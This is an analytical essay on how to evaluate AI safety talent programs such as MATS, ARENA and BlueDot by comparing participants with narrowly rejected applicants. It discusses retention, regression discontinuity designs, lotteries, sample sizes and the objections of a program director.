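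That reply is persuasive about whether people enter the field but less so about how much they achieve. If a researcher does ten times as much useful work as an average one, bringing their career forward by six months adds the equivalent of five years of average work. Giving an average person an extra 30 percent chance of a ten-year career adds an expected three years. A program can at least describe its strongest alumni separately, choosing them by a rule it sets in advance. Holton and Yagudin did something close to this when they named both typical researchers from the camp and those they considered most impactful.

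An evaluator also cannot judge from a job title how good someone's work is or whether it reduces risk. Holton and Yagudin did not try to judge quality and assumed that more AI safety research is good. Kidd pointed out that researchers seriously disagree even about whether training models on human feedback, a standard technique, has helped or harmed safety. An evaluator cannot settle such disputes, but could ask several experts to rate a sample of alumni's work without telling them which program it came from. Publishing a breakdown by employer and research topic would also let funders apply their own views about which work helps safety.

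Retention can also understate a program's effect. Someone who entered the field in 2023 because of the program, but would otherwise have entered in 2025, looks the same in a 2026 follow-up as someone the program did not affect. Kidd describes speeding people into AI safety careers as MATS's main goal. In the 2024 survey, 10 percent of alumni reported that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months.

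BlueDot makes a similar case for its 85 alumni who already wanted to enter the field, but does not estimate how much sooner the course got them there. An average of six months would mean about 42 extra years of work at roughly £3,500 per year of work, while an average of one month would mean seven extra years at about £21,000 each. Thomas-Walters notes that the time to a first role is easy to observe, so programs should record when each alumnus started in the field as well as whether they are there now.

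Leaving can be a good result too. One MATS alumnus called the experience slightly negative and came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community, but wondered whether this was "a realization for the better". A short course benefits someone if it helps them discover this before they spend years in the wrong career. AI Safety Camp lets people try the field before they commit to it, so some departures are part of its purpose.

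But a program could excuse every departure this way. The same alumnus reported that MATS had slowed their involvement, and several professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* could no longer justify putting more time into the move. Someone who leaves because nobody will hire them has not necessarily learned that the work is a bad fit. Follow-up surveys should ask people who left whether the reason was the work, the money, the lack of jobs or the program itself.

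### Whether the field lacks junior researchers

The value of a placement also depends on what the field is short of. Weronika Żurek, whose review Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programs in 2026. In an October 2026 interview published by BlueDot Impact, Erwan estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people work full-time to make AI go well. On these estimates, research programs would graduate about as many fellows in one year as there are people working full-time in the field.

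If 80 percent of 2,000 fellows stayed, they would need 1,600 places, more than twice the number the field added between 2022 and 2025. The real need is lower, because some people attend more than one fellowship and others already have jobs to return to. But unless the field grows much faster than it did in those years, either retention will fall or many fellows will take places that other capable people wanted.

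Żurek finds the shortages among senior mentors, experienced operations staff, grantmakers and people who build up the field. Employers in the MATS interviews similarly reported many talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. They expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI took over more of it.

Erwan still considers talent the bottleneck, and the two views are compatible if the missing talent is mostly senior. Today's juniors are also the obvious source of future mentors, so training them could help later even if employers can't hire them all now. But that benefit takes years to appear and depends on alumni finding someone to learn from in the meantime.

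For a program that trains junior researchers, a high retention rate is therefore weaker evidence of value in 2026 than it was in 2022. The program's follow-up should record what roles alumni hold and whether they supervise anyone. Ten alumni who each become able to manage three newcomers may do more for the field than thirty who win junior posts that drew hundreds of applicants.

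## Comparing participants with rejected applicants

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, reviewed what 17 AI safety training programs had published about their results. The programs included MATS, ARENA, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot Impact, and she had no stake in any of them. None of the programs had compared its participants with people who did not take part. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, one gave a cost per outcome that included all its costs, and none had set its outcome measures before a cohort began.

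The missing comparison group is the most serious of these gaps, because without one the only evidence of what alumni would have done without the programs is alumni's opinions and evaluators' guesses. It may also be the easiest gap to fill, since Thomas-Walters points out that the programs turn away most applicants, score them numerically and keep their contact details. (BlueDot's 2022 course, which offered places to three-quarters of applicants, was an exception.) ML4Good, which was not among the 17, said in reply to the audit that it would aim to publish a comparison group for its next cohort.

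### Which rejected applicants to compare

Comparing participants with everyone the program rejected is simple but misleading. Suppose 60 percent of participants work in AI safety 18 months later, against 10 percent of all rejected applicants. Much of that 50-point gap is a selection effect. At MATS in 2026, for example, a language model did an early screen that removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Few of them would have found a safety job soon even if MATS had admitted them. The comparison is mainly useful as a warning sign, since a program has a problem if its participants do no better than everyone it rejected.

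Near-miss applicants make a much fairer comparison, because assessors cannot rank people precisely. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who looked back at early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating had barely changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and the two who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If scores are that noisy, luck largely decides whether an applicant lands just above or just below the cutoff.

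Staff have to find the right cutoff, though, which takes some care at MATS. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* describes how the program chose its 2026 fellows. A language model scored applications on research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and about 600 people went on to the next stage. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted, and MATS made its offers from their lists. Almost nobody who scored just high enough to reach the mentors got into the program, so comparing them with people who scored just too low would mean comparing two groups, almost none of whom attended. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that none of the 14 lowest scorers who advanced in the normal way appeared on any mentor's list.

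The mentors' own lists are a better source. The last person a mentor took and the first person that mentor left on the waitlist are probably close in merit, and an evaluator can combine many such pairs. This also works for MATS cohorts before 2026, in which each mentor's team assessed its own applicants without central review.

Even near-miss applicants are, on average, a little weaker than the people who narrowly got in. A regression discontinuity design deals with this by using the scores themselves. The evaluator plots the outcome against the application score, fits one line to the rejected applicants and another to the admitted ones, and measures the jump between the lines at the cutoff. In its simplest form, where both lines have the same slope, the equation is:

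outcome = *a* + *b* × (score − cutoff) + *J* × admitted

"Admitted" is 1 for people the program accepted and 0 for the others. The slope *b* reflects the tendency of stronger applicants to do better anyway, and *J* is the effect of admission for someone at the cutoff. The method works only if nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff. If staff moved applicants they favored above it, *J* would also include the effect of whatever made staff favor them. An evaluator can check for this by testing whether achievements from before the application, such as publications, also jump at the cutoff.

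A discontinuity design works very well when a program fixes its admission standard in advance. Someone from ML4Good objected that cutoffs are not always arbitrary, because a program may admit everyone who passes a fixed standard and run a smaller cohort if few do. But the same commenter expected the 15th and 16th candidates to be much alike.

A lottery is a stronger design still. The program admits its clear favorites, rejects applicants who are clearly not ready, and draws lots for the remaining places among those it cannot separate. Chance alone decides who attends among these applicants, so evaluators don't need to estimate a slope. Some commenters on the audit thought this unfair at a critical point in someone's career. Another replied that ranking the best applicants is mostly noise, and that a program could announce the draw beforehand and give those who lose a certificate saying they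 had qualified. If applicants know the rules, a draw for the last few places seems no less fair than ranking people whom the program cannot reliably tell apart.

### What a cutoff comparison found in research funding

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used this approach on a Dutch grant of up to €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a doctorate. The funder ranked applicants and funded those above a strict cutoff. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked rejected applicants.

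Later, 26 percent of the narrow winners won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of the narrow losers. Ten to sixteen years after the competition, 28 percent of the winners and 19 percent of the losers were full professors. The winners also received about €180,000 more in later grants over the first eight years. No other pair of neighboring ranks differed significantly in their chances of winning a mid-career grant, which is good evidence that the first grant caused the gap.

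Differences in who applied for later funding explain part of this result. Of the narrow winners, 59 percent applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 40 percent of the narrow losers. The winners' publications and citations showed no jump at the cutoff, so the grant advanced careers without measurably improving the research. A fellowship could do the same, which is a reason to have experts rate alumni's work in addition to counting their jobs.

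The lower application rate among unsuccessful applicants may also mean that rejection discourages people. Comparing participants with near-miss applicants can therefore overstate what the program adds, because nobody would have been rejected without the program. Staff could look into this by asking both groups how many safety jobs and fellowships they applied for after the decision.

A later study by the Research on Research Institute found a much smaller effect. It covered more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programs in four countries, according to the institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*. Among all applicants, 26 percent of those who won early funding won more funding later, compared with 15 percent of those who did not. Among applicants close to the cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 percent. Most of the 11-point gap was a selection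 effect, and the study could not completely rule out that all of it was. A training program that compared its alumni with everyone it rejected could likewise mistake a selection effect for an effect of the training.

### Running the comparison on past cohorts

Thomas-Walters's main proposal is for staff to take the old application scores, find out what people on both sides of the cutoff are doing now, and compare the two groups. This needs no new cohort. Tracing 240 people at 15 minutes each would take about 60 hours.

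The program has to settle whether it may use the old records before anyone opens them, because applicants gave their details for an admissions decision, not for research on their careers. Thomas-Walters recommends either asking for fresh consent or documenting why the program has a legitimate interest in the research, replacing names with codes and reporting nothing about individuals. Asking for consent is more courteous, but rejected applicants may refuse or ignore the request more often than alumni do, which would bring back non-response bias. A consent checkbox on future application forms would avoid most of the difficulty.

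Next, staff write down the outcome and the analysis. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome and publications as the secondary one. Counting from the decision makes sense because rejected applicants have no program end date. The plan should also state how close to the cutoff an applicant's score must be for them to be included in the comparison. If two people scored each application, the usual gap between their scores is a sensible guide to that distance.

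One commenter worried that a program could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the results looked good. Publicly posting a dated plan and committing to publish the results whatever they are largely prevents this.

The person who classifies the outcomes should not know who got in. Alumni often list the fellowship on LinkedIn, so one member of staff can copy each person's employer, job title and dates into a spreadsheet, leaving out the fellowship, and a second can classify the outcomes from the spreadsheet. Staff should also search equally hard for both groups. If they email alumni twice and rejected applicants once, they will find more of the alumni's jobs.

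Some narrowly rejected applicants will have attended later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied to an earlier cohort. Moving successful reapplicants into the participant group would take the most persistent people out of the comparison group. Both successful reapplicants and people who turned down an offer should stay in the group the first decision assigned them to.

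The gap between admitted and near-miss applicants shrinks when some admitted applicants don't attend and some near-miss applicants get in later, but the evaluator can correct for this. Suppose attending raises someone's chance of a safety job by 20 percentage points. If 77 percent of admitted applicants attend, as at ARENA 8.0, and 25 percent of near-miss applicants get in later, the expected gap is 20 × (0.77 − 0.25), or about 10 points. Dividing the gap by the difference in attendance recovers the 20 points, provided that an offer helps only those who attend. Near-miss applicants who attend a different fellowship need no correction if the evaluator wants to know what this program adds to a field that already has others, but the evaluator should report how many did.

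### How many people the comparison needs

Most programs are too small to learn much from one cohort. With *n* people in each group and about half of them succeeding, the smallest gap that a study can reliably detect is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*) ≈ 1.98 ÷ √*n*

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent when there is no real effect. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, meaning it would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five.

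A discontinuity design needs more people because admission and score rise together, and the analysis has to separate their contributions to the difference in outcomes. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff and straight lines fit the relationship between score and outcome well, the design needs four times as many people for the same precision. With the same number of people, the smallest detectable gap doubles.

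| People in each group | Roughly equivalent to | Near-miss comparison or lottery | Discontinuity design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One ARENA cohort | 36 points | 72 points |
| 120 | One MATS cohort | 18 points | 36 points |
| 143 | ARENA 4.0 to 8.0 together | 17 points | 33 points |
| 400 | Several programs together | 10 points | 20 points |
| 1,600 | Most of a year's fellows across the field | 5 points | 10 points |

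With 30 people in each group, a gap of 36 points means something like 68 percent against 32 percent. Few programs could expect an effect that large. The stricter tests at BlueDot and AI Safety Camp suggested effects of six to eight points, which would take roughly 600 to 1,100 people in each group to detect at these success rates. The table also understates the detectable gap for near-miss comparisons, because they should include only participants who narrowly got in. If half of a MATS cohort narrowly got in, each group would have 60 people and the detectable gap would be 26 points.

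A small study can still be worth publishing, but "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no effect". Suppose 18 of 30 participants and 14 of 30 narrowly rejected applicants work in AI safety. The difference is 13 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −12 to +38. The report should give the whole interval, because the program could be useless or excellent.

Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) ran into this problem in *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural or attitudinal changes*. EAGx conferences are regional meetings for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Fodor and Tidmarsh, who helped organize the 2023 conference in Australia, surveyed attendees before it and six months later, and asked the same questions of people who had not attended. They compared how much each group changed on 20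 measures, such as friends in the movement, donations and job applications.

Only donations showed a significant difference, and Fodor and Tidmarsh think it was spurious. The question covered the previous six months, so people who gave once a year appeared to have stopped giving. Fodor and Tidmarsh concluded that attitudes and behavior were very stable and that they could rule out effects above about 20 percent on most measures.

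Only 78 people completed both surveys. A reader calculated that a study of that size would detect a difference of 0.2 points on the survey's scales only about 23 percent of the time, and that it would need around 200 people in each group to reach 80 percent. Attendees also started with more friends in the movement, an average of 12.9 compared with 4.9 for the others, perhaps because more of the attendees were students. Applicants who were narrowly rejected from the conference might have matched the attendees better.

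The study gives good reason to doubt that the conference changed most attendees much, though it could easily have missed large changes in a few. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest that a larger conference could choose by lottery among about 60 borderline applicants. That would remove any systematic difference between the groups at the start, but with 30 people in each, the comparison would still miss most realistic effects on careers.

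Pooling data across programs is the best way to deal with small cohorts. The programs do not need the same scoring system, as RoRI showed with funders whose scales and procedures varied widely. The researchers estimated each program's cutoff and selected the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it. Each funder prepared its own data with a common script and shared them through a secure platform, without sharing records of individual publications. Training programs could do the same if they agreed on one definition of AI safety work and one follow-up date.

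They would also have to match people across programs, since someone who narrowly missed a place at ARENA may have been a MATS fellow that year. Kairos, which supports AI safety talent programs, is building a database that could help, called Talent Commons, to share information about participants and job applicants with their consent. A pooled result would describe the average program and could hide a poor one among several good ones, but it would still be far more than anyone has now.

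### Ryan Kidd's objections and the replies

Kidd, MATS's co-director, responded to the audit at length. Kidd's strongest objections are to another commenter's proposal to hold a lottery for one MATS intake. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and Kidd regards the mentors, rather than the fellows, as MATS's main client. The best mentors want to work only with the most promising applicants, and are much scarcer than strong fellows. Kidd argues that a lottery that sent a leading mentor a slightly weaker fellow would waste the mentor's time and might cause the mentor to leave MATS. Kidd also expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, within a few years, so every cohort matters. MATS's most important results, such as new organizations and leading jobs, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear.

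These are good reasons not to randomize a whole MATS cohort, but weak objections to studying past cohorts. As Thomas-Walters replied, such a study requires no lottery, gives no mentor an unwanted fellow and makes no cohort worse. Staff could also have an answer within weeks, because the applicants MATS rejected in spring 2025 passed the 18-month mark in autumn 2026. If time is as short as Kidd believes, it is all the more important to find out soon whether the money and the mentors' hours are well spent.

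Because MATS mainly aims to speed up participants' progress, Thomas-Walters suggests comparing how long the two groups take to find a first safety job. If the typical participant took five months and the typical near-miss applicant took eleven, the program saved people half a year, even if 60 percent of each group have safety jobs after 18 months. Comparing the groups would also test the MATS survey's findings on how much sooner alumni published, which are currently based on the alumni's own estimates.

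Kidd doubted that even a successful trial would change much. It might help people compare fellowships with academic grants or other ways of reducing AI risk, or help MATS staff decide whether to work on something else. But those are large decisions. Thomas-Walters puts spending on AI safety talent programs at $70 million or more, and a funder choosing between a bigger fellowship and more research grants needs that comparison.

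A harder problem is that a cutoff study reveals little about the strongest participants. The commenter from ML4Good considered the best three of 15 participants the main reason to run a bootcamp, and could not recall anyone admitted near the bottom who was later among the best. No applicant who narrowly missed admission resembles those three, so comparing the 15th candidate with the 16th could show no effect even if the program greatly changed the top three's careers.

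Thomas-Walters accepts that the method estimates the effect only at the cutoff, and argues that this is the number a funder needs when deciding whether a program should take 70 people instead of 60. That is right, because the extra ten would come from just below the current cutoff. But whether the program should exist at all also depends on its effect on the strongest participants. For them, evaluators still have to rely on weaker evidence, such as what applicants said they would do if rejected, and detailed histories of individual careers.

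Kidd said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has done several detailed but unpublished investigations of MATS's impact. Kidd suspected that its grantmakers may judge such programs better than outside evaluators could, because judging AI safety research takes specialist knowledge. Another commenter replied that choosing the best available grant is different from measuring a program's effects. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better, but thought it would be hard to recruit.

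Applicants, smaller donors and other programs cannot learn from the investigations or check them, even if they are excellent, and nobody outside knows whether they included a comparison group. Specialist knowledge also matters less for this study, since an evaluator can count who has a full-time safety job without judging whose research is best. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering an internal project to set clearer standards for how grantees track their outcomes. If it went ahead, it could ask every program it funds to keep application scores, request permission for follow-up and measure the same outcome at 18 months, which would make a pooled comparison possible within two years.
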